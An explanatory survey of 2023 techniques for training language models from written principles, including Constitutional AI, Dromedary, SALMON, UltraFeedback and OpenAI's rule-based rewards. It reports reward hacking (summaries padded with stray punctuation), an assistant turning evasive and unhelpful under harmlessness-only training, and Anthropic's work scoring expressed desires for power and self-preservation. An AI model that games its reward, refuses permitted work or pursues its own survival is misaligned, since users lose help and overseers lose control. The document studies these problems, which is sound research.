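# Training Language Models from Written Principles in 2023: Dromedary, Open Constitutional AI and Rule-Based Rewards

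## AI feedback in 2023 and what it means to keep the rules written

AI feedback is a method of training language models in which a model, instead of a person, judges which answers are better. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, in which annotators compare pairs of answers and the developer trains a model to give the kind of answers they prefer. Because human comparisons take time and money, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used a model to make some of them, guided by a short list of written principles called a constitution.

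In 2023 many projects began using a language model to judge answers, most of them without a written list of principles. They used a capable model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, to pick the better of two answers and trained on its choice. A few projects kept written principles: Dromedary and its successor Dromedary-2, from Carnegie Mellon University and IBM; open reproductions of Constitutional AI; and OpenAI's rule-based rewards. The two groups differ less sharply than this suggests, and understanding how they differ first requires knowing the ordinary training pipeline.

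### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since both occur on the web. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect requests with good answers and continue training the model to predict those answers. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford-led project that simulates the whole pipeline cheaply, used 10,000 such examples to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, a small base model from Meta. The project set aside another 10,000 requests for comparisons and 20,000 unlabeled requests for reinforcement learning.

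Comparisons carry information that example answers lack, namely which of two passable answers is better. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to one request and an annotator marks the better one; the result is a preference pair. From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, which takes a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The usual loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

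$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Applied to the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, it gives the probability that the preferred answer wins, and training makes that probability as high as possible across all pairs. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same request.

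In the reinforcement learning stage the assistant writes answers to fresh requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The common algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between sampling answers and making small, limited updates. The quantity it maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y) \,\big], \qquad d(x,y) = \log p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) - \log p_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$$

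where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the model in training and $p_{\text{start}}$ the fine-tuned model it started from. The term $\beta\, d(x,y)$ is a charge for drifting away from the starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price. It guards against reward hacking, in which the assistant raises its score by exploiting faults in the reward model without giving better answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, met what was possibly a mild case at Google: after training, their summaries often ended in superfluous full stops and spaces, which the researchers stripped out before showing the summaries to human raters.

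Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, does without a separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(x,y_w) - \beta\, d(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bradley-Terry expression again, with $\beta\, d(x,y)$ in place of the score. This term measures how much more likely the model in training is to give an answer than the starting model was.

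The annotator's standard doesn't appear in these formulas, except through which answer carries the subscript $w$. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey written from a statistical point of view, AI feedback replaces the human probability $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ of preferring one answer with a model's probability $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. The open questions are how well this proxy matches human judgement and how its bias affects later training. With a judge prompt, the proxy becomes $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, c)$, where $c$ is the researchers' written instructions for comparing the answers.

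### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues used written principles twice. In the critique-and-revision phase, they took an assistant that was helpful but not yet harmless and gave it requests designed to provoke bad answers. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then told the assistant to identify anything harmful or illegal in its reply and to rewrite the reply without it. The revised reply calls the break-in an invasion of privacy and advises against it. Each principle is a pair of such instructions, one for critique and one for revision. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each of four rounds of critique and revision. They then fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

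In the preference phase, the newly fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request meant to provoke a harmful response. A separate judging model received the conversation, both answers and one principle as a multiple-choice question. One of the 16 principles for this phase directs the judge to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge's probabilities for (A) and (B) became the label, so a 60 to 40 split was kept rather than rounded to a definite choice. The constitution covered only harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of the AI-labeled comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then proceeded as in RLHF.

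### What researchers told their judges in 2023

The projects that followed had various aims, and their judge prompts reflect them. Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap substitute for human annotators, including their faults, so that other researchers could try out training methods before paying for real labels. They built 13 simulated annotators from three OpenAI models with differing prompts, and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. They put the wording of the prompts in a code repository rather than in the paper. The paper does print the guideline for the human annotators being imitated, which lists some questions about helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, then ends with an instruction to decide "based on your own preference". Two of the simulated annotators had a real rule to follow, one to prefer long answers and the other to prefer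 short ones. These opposing rules would be absurd in a constitution, but they make sense for simulating a crowd with mixed tastes.

Nobody had written down a preference for longer answers, but human annotators chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated pool 64%. PPO on simulated labels increased the average answer from 278 characters to 638 after 20 steps and 863 after 80. Training on human labels also lengthened answers, to 683 characters after 40 steps. Bai and colleagues had warned of this kind of problem, writing that developers cannot avoid choosing principles for a system, "even if they remain hidden or implicit".

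Google's researchers instead asked whether AI labels could match human ones, and they published their prompts. The shortest, called "Base", describes the judge as an expert rater of summaries and instructs it to "output 1 or 2 to indicate which summary is better". The main summarisation results used a "Detailed" version, which defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality at some length, much as a manual for human raters would. For the two dialogue tasks, the researchers used one-line instructions to "choose the most helpful and honest response" or "choose the most harmful response". They let the judge decide what counts as harmful, apart from giving it two worked examples, one about embezzlement and one about ransomware.

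In Lee and colleagues' experiments, human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for RLHF. In the harmlessness task, they rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. The researchers also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Given these results, developers who only wanted a better assistant had little reason to write a constitution. But the raters used their own sense of quality and harm, and the researchers had not set a particular standard, so the results can't show whether a model followed one.

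In October 2023 two more works set the pattern for open models. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) published a dataset of about 256,000 answers rated by GPT-4. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, then used DPO on preference pairs from that dataset to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter assistant. Zephyr's developers did not need to write their own judge prompt, so whatever standard their model learned at this stage came from the text that Cui and colleagues had given to GPT-4.

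### When a principle counts as explicit

All these projects gave the judge some text, so the presence of text does not distinguish the ones that kept their rules written. A more useful test is whether someone has written the principle down, the training procedure uses that text, and changing the text changes the training signal.

The pull towards long answers in AlpacaFarm does not count as a written principle because it was not written down. A company's published statement of values does not count either if no training step takes it as input. This second condition matters for the political case for constitutions. Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that written principles let the public scrutinise and debate a system's general rules, though the reasons behind any single decision stay opaque. That debate is of limited value if the principles do not affect the model.

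The hardest part to establish is that changing the text changes the signal, because a judge may return much the same labels whatever principle it receives. In the notation above, $P_{\text{AI}}$ has to differ between one text $c$ and another. Bai and colleagues offer informal evidence that it does. They rewrote principles to discourage preachy and accusatory answers, and behaviour seemed to them to improve. Google's comparison of its two summarisation preambles is closer to an experiment.

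The test allows for degrees, and it probably should. Google's one-line dialogue prompts pass it only weakly. "Helpful and honest" is written down, the judge receives it, and changing the words would change the labels. But the standard the judge applies comes almost entirely from its earlier training rather than from the prompt.

UltraFeedback is hard to classify because its rating instructions were detailed, though nobody called them a constitution. For each of 63,967 requests, Cui and colleagues collected answers from four models, chosen from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then rated the four answers together on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each aspect, it received a document describing what every score from 1 to 5 means, and it had to write a rationale with each score. On a question about when to take vitamin D, it gave one answer a 3 for partially complying and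 leaving out relevant factors, and another a 4 because it needed a little more detail. Each answer's final score was the mean of its four aspect scores, and the final scores determined which answer won each pair.

The procedure uses written standards, and a different text would probably have produced different labels, but the paper doesn't test this directly. The closest it comes is a comparison of two reward models, one trained on the averaged aspect scores and the other on a single overall score from GPT-4, each with the same additional human data. Across four sets of human preferences, the first was right 71.0% of the time on average and the second 69.9%. Most of the gap came from one set, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. Cui and colleagues point out another possible cause of the gap. GPT-4 gave the overall scores one answer at a time but rated the aspects with all four answers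 in view, and comparing them may have made its ratings steadier.

UltraFeedback therefore passes, but an important part of its standard, how to weigh one aspect against another, is unwritten. An answer that scores 5 on three aspects and 1 on truthfulness averages 4, the same as an answer that scores 4 on all four. A constitution might well forbid that trade, but here it results from taking the mean, and the description of the method does not justify it.

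The written rules also had different purposes. Cui and colleagues list the scoring documents among their techniques for making GPT-4's ratings less subjective and less random, and they used the documents once, to build the dataset. Bai and colleagues wanted a text they could edit to change the model's objective without collecting new human labels. Zephyr's developers received finished ratings, so they could have changed UltraFeedback's standards only by paying to have the data rated again.

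Cui and colleagues use "principle" for short instructions that they added to the answering models' prompts to vary the answers, so the word does not reliably identify the rules for judging answers. Changing those instructions changes which answers GPT-4 rates, but not the criteria it uses. The scoring documents, which they call a "standard", are much closer to a constitution. Such texts are now usually called rubrics, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubric-based rewards as a recent way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers nobody can check mechanically.

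### Four points of entry

Nearly every project in 2023 put whatever text it had in the judge prompt. The projects that kept a list of principles also used it in other places, and four of those places matter here.

One place to keep written rules is the prompt that generates answers. To make Dromedary in May 2023, Sun, Shen and colleagues placed 16 principles before each request to a base model, then fine-tuned the same model on the answers with the principles removed (*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*). The method uses no preference pairs or judge. A developer who changes a principle has to generate the answers again and repeat the fine-tuning.

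In critique and revision, the principle is applied after the model has written a first answer. Anthropic introduced the method in December 2022, and Hugging Face published a recipe for using it with open models in February 2024. This method too requires new training answers when a principle is added.

Developers can also give the reward model principles as input. In RLHF and Constitutional AI, the reward model receives only a request $x$ and an answer $y$, so developers can't change the principles behind its training labels without retraining it. In *SALMON*, the October 2023 paper that produced Dromedary-2, Sun, Shen and colleagues trained a reward model that also takes the principles $c$, so $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y,c)$. The developer can then change the scores during reinforcement learning by editing the principles, without any new labels.

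The fourth point is the reward formula. OpenAI described an early form of rule-based rewards with GPT-4 in March 2023 and published a full account in July 2024. A model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it contains an apology, and a formula turns the answers into a number that counts towards the reward. This formula is used during reinforcement learning, whereas UltraFeedback's average only sorted answers into winners and losers before training began. The developer has to decide how much weight each rule gets relative to the others.

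## How many principles to write, and how specific to make them

The length and wording of a list of principles depend partly on where in training it is used. An instruction for a model about to write an answer is worded differently from a question for a model comparing two finished answers. A list that must fit into one prompt also has to be shorter than one from which a program draws a single line at a time. The lists discussed here contain from nine to 31 principles and take several grammatical forms.

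### What each form can express

Sun and colleagues wrote Dromedary's 16 principles as named rules of conduct for an assistant: ethical, informative, helpful, question assessment, reasoning, multi-aspect, candor, knowledge recitation, static, clarification, numerical sensitivity, dated knowledge, step-by-step, balanced and informative perspectives, creative, and operational. Under the "ethical" principle, the assistant should "actively discourage users from engaging in illegal, immoral, or harmful topics". Most of the others concern competence more than harm.

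Because the model reads these rules before it writes, they can prescribe a way of working, such as reasoning step by step. They don't indicate how much each rule matters, and they all have to fit in the prompt with the user's request. The principles and five worked examples took up more than 1,700 tokens (word fragments). Sun and colleagues consider this a disadvantage compared with Constitutional AI, which applies a rule to an existing answer and can therefore use a list of any length. They note that Anthropic's assistant Claude already used at least 58 rules.

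For Dromedary-2, Sun and colleagues used 31 principles, 17 for generating answers and 14 for the reward model. The reward model's principles describe a finished answer, and the researchers gave each one a negative counterpart for training. Under the positive version of "Concise", a response should deal with the task efficiently, "conveying the necessary information succinctly". Under the negative version, it should "circumvent directly addressing the task". A rambling answer that eventually reaches the point satisfies neither, so the two are not strict opposites. Neither version specifies how serious a breach is. The researchers included the negative versions to teach the reward model to follow prohibitions, so that developers could later add new ones, such as "The AI should avoid commenting its own response".

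The critique-and-revision pairs that Hugging Face adopted from Anthropic work by removing faults, so they suit principles that prohibit something but are less suited to principles that set a positive standard, because a dull but harmless answer contains nothing to remove.

OpenAI's rules are the narrowest. One example in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) is that "refusals should not be judgemental toward the user". The paper turns this into a true-or-false statement about a reply, that it contains language criticising the user's request or values, and illustrates it with "That request is reprehensible." A model can judge whether the statement is true, and a developer who sees too many scolding refusals knows which rule to check. A separate policy, not the rule, determines when the assistant should refuse. In the paper's experiments, that policy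 covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.

### One principle about humanity

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (October 2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a single general principle could replace a list of specific ones. They chose five traits that they did not want an assistant to express: desire for power, desire for self-preservation, desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. They stressed that they were studying what models write and did not claim that models want anything.

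The specific list had 20 principles, four for each trait, phrased as comparisons such as "Which of these responses indicates less of a desire for power and control?" Such a comparison always produces a winner, even when both responses are bad. The experiment's "single principle" was a general list of nine versions of one idea, and the program drew one at random for each comparison. In one version, for example, the question is which response would appeal to someone who "deeply loves humanity and has humanity's best interests at heart".

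Kundu and colleagues used these lists to train reward models with 175 billion parameters. They trained one with the 20 specific principles on about 99,000 questions about the five traits, and another with the humanity principles on the same questions and pairs of answers. The same base model supplied the labels for both, so any difference between the two reward models had to come from the text of the principles. Bai and colleagues' informal evidence lacked this controlled change of wording. Kundu and colleagues trained a further reward model with the humanity principles on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits.

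To test the reward models, the researchers had them score a harmless and a risky answer to the same question, such as whether the assistant ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals. They used nine sets of about 1,000 such questions and counted how often the harmless answer scored higher. On some traits the humanity principles did nearly as well as the specific ones. They did poorly on self-identity, where the harmless answer scored higher nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has a weaker connection to the good of humanity. One of their specific principles for it asks which answer is "most consistent with Parfit's views on identity", after the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that personal identity matters less than people think. Concern for humanity does not obviously lead to that view, so a developer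 who wants a model to reflect it has to write a specific principle.

The general principles did better on ordinary harm. The researchers collected 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful one. Both reward models trained on the humanity principles picked that answer more often than the one trained on the specific list. Of these two, the model trained on the wider range of questions was trained on no data that targeted ordinary harm, yet it also beat a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The specific list gave finer control over the five traits it named. Larger reward models trained on that list recognised those traits better than smaller ones did, but were less accurate on ordinary harm.

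Kundu and colleagues then trained assistants with reinforcement learning. One used a reward model trained on the humanity principles and 97,706 human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated this assistant about as helpful as one trained with ordinary Constitutional AI, and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less desire for power or survival, although this was scored by the reward model trained on the specific list rather than by people. An assistant trained without the helpfulness data became evasive after about 250 training steps, often opening its replies with "I am not designed to", and grew steadily less helpful.

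The researchers trained reward models at five sizes, from 6.4 to 175 billion parameters, and recognition of the traits jumped somewhere between 52 and 175 billion. With the specific principles, the 52-billion model already handled desire for power and risk-seeking reasonably well. With the humanity principles, smaller models learned to recognise ordinary harm, but only the 175-billion model learned to recognise the traits. This was discouraging for open projects, since Dromedary had 65 billion parameters and Zephyr seven billion. However, a judge with 175 billion parameters supplied the labels throughout, so the experiment shows how large a model had to be to learn from such labels but leaves open how large a judge has to be to produce them. The threshold may also not hold for models other than Anthropic's from 2023, since parameter count is only a rough measure of ability.

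### Who decides what counts as harm

Mu and colleagues object to principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" because they leave the model "a large amount of discretion to decide what is harmful". A company that deploys an assistant needs to decide which requests the assistant should refuse and in what tone. They give the example of some human annotators who, when ranking answers to requests about self-harm, favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The instructions didn't cover this, so the annotators relied on their own assumptions, as a model has to when its principle is vague.

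They also argue that models answer narrow questions more accurately. In their experience, a model is better at deciding whether a text contains an apology than at rating it against a whole policy. Even narrow questions need a capable model, though. On 518 replies that they had labeled by hand, the average accuracy of the yes-or-no judgements rose from 44% for their smallest model to 94% for their largest.

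Kundu and colleagues largely accept the objection about discretion. They call it a "potentially huge problem" that their approach leaves the meaning of "good for humanity" to the AI system. The interpretation will depend on the model's pretraining data, and they expect it to vary with culture, language and era. They also warn that a model trained on a general principle may look robustly harmless but still fail unpredictably.

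The argument for broad principles is that developers cannot foresee every trait they should worry about. With the specific approach, they have to write new questions and new principles for each trait, so they can cover only the ones they have thought of. Legal theorists have long dealt with the same problem. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares models to judges, who have to balance competing considerations when statutes and precedents do not settle a case. He cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that people who make rules for the future don't know what facts will arise and are uncertain about their own aims. The comparison also shows a weakness of broad principles, because judges in Caputo's account give reasons that later courts can use, while a model that only returns a probability for answer (A) leaves no reasons to examine.

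OpenAI and Anthropic were solving different problems. OpenAI's rules govern the handling of unsafe requests in a few areas where the company already knows what it wants, so a broad principle would leave out details it could specify. Anthropic's experiment was about behaviour that nobody had yet listed, so nobody could write a narrow rule for it. Kundu and colleagues conclude that both broad and narrow principles have value.

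### When two principles conflict

A user asks the assistant to find a hacking forum on the dark web. According to a principle of helpfulness, the assistant should fulfil the instruction, but according to a principle of harmlessness, it should not take part in risky activities. Each project resolves this conflict in its own way.

In Dromedary, the model selects which rules to apply by naming them in "internal thoughts" before it answers. In the researchers' worked example, a question about who is president of the United States in 2025, it names the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge. For the hacking forum, it would presumably name the ethical principle, and perhaps the helpful one too. The list does not rank its principles, but the wording of the ethical one favours caution because it includes an instruction to prioritise user safety. Sun and colleagues concede that balancing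 competing principles "may result in unexpected behavior".

Constitutional AI draws one principle at random for each comparison, so each label depends on a single principle. Across the dataset, different principles produce labels based on different standards, and the reward model learns a mixture of them. Kundu and colleagues report that earlier work had found random sampling more robust than using one principle throughout. However, contradictions between principles can go unnoticed under this system, and their own list contains an example. Under one principle on self-identity, the better answer is the one with "greater belief in the continuity of identity", while under another it is the one that avoids implying a persistent identity across time. On a plain reading, these principles would often give opposite labels to the same pair of answers.

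Random sampling does not settle the hacking request, however, because Anthropic trained for helpfulness with human comparisons instead of its constitution. The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore depended partly on how many comparisons of each kind the researchers used, which was not written in any principle. Kundu and colleagues used equal numbers.

When SALMON labels pairs of answers for the reward model, it uses the principle with the largest score gap. In an invented example, one answer names a forum and the other refuses. If the judge favours the first by 0.8 under the helpfulness principle and the second by 2.5 under the harmlessness principle, the refusal wins the label. The procedure measures how clearly two answers differ, not how much the difference matters, so a wide gap on conciseness would override a narrow gap on harm. During reinforcement learning, SALMON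 instead draws three principles at random for each request. The researchers made the ethical principle more likely to be drawn for requests meant to provoke harm, which gave it priority without stating that priority in the rules.

Sun and colleagues published answers to this request among examples they describe as cherry-picked. They sampled 64 answers from Dromedary-2 before its reinforcement learning and had the reward model choose the best under different principles. With helpfulness principles, it chose a long reply that warns against the dark web, explains what it is and recommends legitimate sites for learning about security. With harmlessness principles, it chose a short refusal. With honesty principles, it chose a reply in which the assistant says it cannot search the dark web. The principles changed how the assistant refused more than whether it refused. None of the chosen answers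 named a forum, probably because the model that wrote them had already learned from a list of principles that included an ethical one.

The same tension appears in a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers applied SALMON to the base model LLaMA-2-70b with different sets of principles.

| Principles used in training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
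| None (base model) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Helpful | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Harmless | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The shifts are small, but each set of principles improved its own score and lowered the other.

At OpenAI, people fix the ranking of possible replies before any model judges one. Under the policy, each request belongs to a category, which determines whether the assistant should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with more care. If the hacking forum question counts as a request for criminal advice that calls for a brief refusal, the ideal reply is a short apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a reply that names a forum is unacceptable. The long reply that SALMON chose under helpful principles would probably lose marks here, since a refusal should have no excess words. If the user had instead asked the assistant to classify a text about harmful material,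 the policy could require it to comply. The policy's writers resolve these conflicts in advance so that the judging model doesn't have to, which makes requests they did not foresee difficult to handle.

### Who writes the principles

In most of these projects, the researchers wrote the lists of principles themselves and claimed little authority for them. Sun and colleagues say they "brainstormed" Dromedary's principles, drawing on Constitutional AI, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot and research into prompts that improve a model's performance. They call the design exploratory and want a wider group of stakeholders to redo it. They left testing the effect of adding or removing individual principles to future work, so no evidence supports the choice of 16. Kundu and colleagues say they chose the exact wording of their humanity principles "somewhat arbitrarily". Mu and colleagues assume that the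 relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on a policy, and they treat its design as outside the scope of their paper. They used a simplified example policy for their experiments.

Later researchers have tried to derive principles from more people. In Collective Constitutional AI (2024), members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. Inverse Constitutional AI uses a model to guess which principles would explain people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) argue that choices alone cannot identify the principles behind them. In one of their examples, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers ask for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. A model might infer that the annotator wanted more detail, but the annotator's written explanation was that the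 other answer sounded a little snarky and dismissive.

Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore starts from reasons that people have written down. It uses preference pairs with the annotators' explanations, and a survey in which people described the values that AI should follow in general. Bell and colleagues want both because principles that a model already obeys rarely come up when people compare its answers. In the explanations, people wrote mostly about direct and correct answers, while safety, fairness and tone came up much more often in the survey.

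A language model rewrites each statement as one or more general principles. The method then groups similar principles, has a model summarise the central ones in each group, and scores the results. It keeps principles from the explanations if they predict people's choices well, and principles from the survey if they are similar to what many respondents wrote. For the survey, it also uses a form of grouping designed to preserve minority views, assuming that each group should represent at least three contributions.

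This broadens the source of the principles, but a model still rewrites and summarises what people said, so its interpretation affects the final text. Some requests also don't work as standards for judging answers. One respondent wanted the AI to remember past conversations, and the method turned this into a principle, although memory is a feature that developers have to build.

In a survey, participants strongly preferred the resulting constitution to one produced by Inverse Constitutional AI, both for their own use and for governing AI more widely. They also considered it more coherent, pluralistic and morally grounded. The survey is evidence that people accept the text, but it doesn't measure the text's effect in training. Bell and colleagues trained models on the two constitutions and found that benchmark scores hardly differed, but that the model trained on their own constitution put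 more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

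## Generating training data from principles in the prompt (Self-Align and Dromedary)

Developers can apply written principles before any answer exists by putting them in the prompt of the model that writes the training data. Sun and colleagues developed this approach, called Self-Align, as an alternative to distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a finished assistant. Two well-known open assistants of early 2023 used distillation. Alpaca learned from 52,000 answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and Vicuna learned from about 70,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT. A distilled model takes on its teacher's standards, but its developers have no written version of those standards to read or edit.

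Self-Align needs no teacher model. It uses the base model LLaMA-65B, the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, to generate both the requests and the answers. CMU and IBM trained the resulting model, Dromedary, in April and May 2023 and released it for research under LLaMA's non-commercial licence. Sun and colleagues presented the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

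### Generating the requests

The requests came from two sources. One was Self-Instruct, an existing technique in which a model reads sample tasks and generates more. The researchers began with 175 tasks written by people. LLaMA generated new ones, a filter removed poor or repetitive ones, and the rest joined the pool for the next round.

For the other source, Sun and colleagues wrote down 20 types of question that a model with fixed knowledge can't answer or may answer wrongly, such as those about future events, real-time information or a random person. Each type had a topic and a sample question, which for real-time information were "Weather" and what the weather is like in New York. LLaMA suggested ten new topics at a time for a given type, and the researchers removed the duplicates. LLaMA then wrote 20 new questions, using 20 combinations of topic and type as hints.

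The researchers called this second procedure "red-teaming", a term that usually means attacking a system to provoke harmful behaviour. Here it mostly meant testing the limits of the model's knowledge. None of the 20 sample questions is a request for help with anything harmful, and the closest is about the right thing to do when you see someone steal from a store. Harmful requests could therefore enter the training data only if LLaMA happened to generate them.

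### Answering with the principles in view

The prompt for the second stage introduces an assistant codenamed Watson, lists the 16 principles as rules it must follow, and then shows five short conversations that Sun and colleagues wrote by hand. Each answer follows a sentence or two of Watson's "internal thoughts".

The first conversation is about who is president of the US in 2025. In its thoughts, the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and names rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge). Its answer follows all three. The assistant says that its knowledge ends in September 2021 and admits that it can't predict who will be president. It then helps as far as it can by saying that Joe Biden was president at that time and that the user should check a current source.

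LLaMA then had to continue the pattern for a generated request. One request was for the names of characters from the 2023 season of the television series *Stranger Things*. LLaMA wrote thoughts that identified a future event and cited rule 12. Its answer repeats the one about the president almost word for word, including the September 2021 date and the offer of further information.

Before training on such answers, the researchers removed the rules, the five conversations and the thoughts, leaving only the request and the final answer. They also changed "Watson" to "Dromedary". For the president question, the training pair would be the question and the reply that begins with the date when the assistant's knowledge ends. The pair doesn't mention rule 12, so the model has to learn from many such pairs when to admit that its knowledge is out of date.

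If $x$ is a request, $c$ the list of principles and $e$ the worked examples, LLaMA produces thoughts $t$ and an answer $y$ together:

$$(t, y) \sim p_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid c, e, x)$$

The next stage drops $t$, $c$ and $e$ and trains a model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The principles appear only in the first expression. They affect the trained model through the answers LLaMA generated with them in its prompt, and no later step checks whether those answers follow the principles.

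The five conversations apply 13 of the 16 rules. They leave out rule 1 (ethical), rule 4 (question assessment) and rule 14 (balanced and informative perspectives), so LLaMA had only the wording of these three, with no example to copy, but it still used them. When asked for the most lethal narcotic, it cited rule 1 in its thoughts and refused to answer. It also relied heavily on rule 14 for the adversarial questions. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the text of the principles influenced the answers.

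However, LLaMA sometimes named a rule without following it, even in examples the researchers had picked to illustrate the method. When prompted to write a paragraph about "your family situation", LLaMA named the rule on asking for clarification, but its answer contained no question and explained that a language model has no family. When prompted for something positive that had happened that day, it named the rule on assessing whether a question is valid and stated that it had no sensors to perceive the world, but then claimed to have "helped many people today". The narcotics refusal is also questionable, because which drug kills most easily is ordinary public health information.

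### Fitting the rules into the prompt

The rules and worked examples took up about 1,800 of the 2,048 tokens that LLaMA could process at once. That left roughly 250 tokens for the request, the thoughts and the answer together, and Sun and colleagues capped the output at 256. They kept the codename Watson at this stage partly because it uses fewer tokens than Dromedary.

Any addition to the list, such as a seventeenth rule or a longer explanation of an existing one, would therefore have taken space from the answers or forced out part of an example. The prompt had no worked example of a harmful request, and adding one would have taken even more space. The cap probably also contributed to the trained model's tendency to write answers that were too short. LLaMA-2, which Meta released later in 2023, eased the problem with a context window of about 4,000 tokens.

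### Principle engraving

Sun and colleagues filtered out low-quality answers, which removed about 29% of the generated requests from the training set.

| Step | From Self-Instruct | From the 20 adversarial types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests generated | 267,597 | 99,121 | 366,718 |
| Pairs left after filtering | 191,628 | 67,250 | 258,878 |
| Longer answers for the final model | not given separately | not given separately | 358,777 |

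They then fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on the 258,878 pairs, a stage they call principle engraving. Training took a single pass through the data, or about 335 steps. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The researchers also included 910 short pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, so that the assistant would identify itself correctly.

The engraved model's prompt still contained a short introduction describing Dromedary as an assistant that tries to be "helpful, ethical and reliable". Removing the 16 rules freed most of the context window for the user's conversation.

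Sun and colleagues report that the engraved model did better on alignment benchmarks than LLaMA with the full prompt. They suggest that a model generalises better when it is trained directly to produce the desired answers. The filter may also have helped by keeping the prompted model's poor answers out of the training set. Their main table of results has no row for LLaMA with the 16 rules in its prompt, so it doesn't show how much engraving improved on prompting alone.

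### Verbose cloning

In early tests, the engraved model's answers were often too brief, and it sometimes recited a relevant passage from Wikipedia without answering the question. The fourth stage, verbose cloning, was meant to correct both faults.

The researchers gave the engraved model a new prompt in which it played "Dromedary (extensive)", an assistant that specialises in long, detailed answers. It answered the generated requests again, with a limit of 512 tokens, and produced 358,777 longer answers. That is nearly 100,000 more than the number of pairs used for engraving, so this stage apparently included many requests whose first answers the filter had rejected. Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the original LLaMA-65B on the longer answers. Like principle engraving, this step relies on context distillation, in which a model learns to behave without a prompt as another model behaved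 with it.

The final Dromedary therefore learned only indirectly from the answers that LLaMA wrote with the principles in its prompt. It was trained on answers from a second model, which had been fine-tuned on LLaMA's answers. A developer who changed one of the 16 principles would have to generate answers twice and fine-tune twice before the change reached the final model.

The prompt that the researchers wrote to make answers longer also contained standards of its own. In it, the assistant says that its foremost objective includes user safety and that it responds to harmful questions by "emphasizing the negative consequences". That policy is more specific than anything in the ethical principle, and it seems to have shaped the final model's refusals in a way that someone reading only the 16 principles would not expect. When a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught,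 Dromedary declines and then lists seven reasons against stealing, including guilt, jail and higher prices for the community. Such a reply would probably count as a fault under Mu and colleagues' rule against judgemental refusals.

### Harmlessness improved more than honesty

The main benchmark was HHH Eval, a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each item shows two answers to a request, and the model scores a point if it gives the better answer a higher probability. Sun and colleagues swapped the order of the answers and combined the results, so that a preference for one position would not affect the score. These were the results in 2023:

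| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
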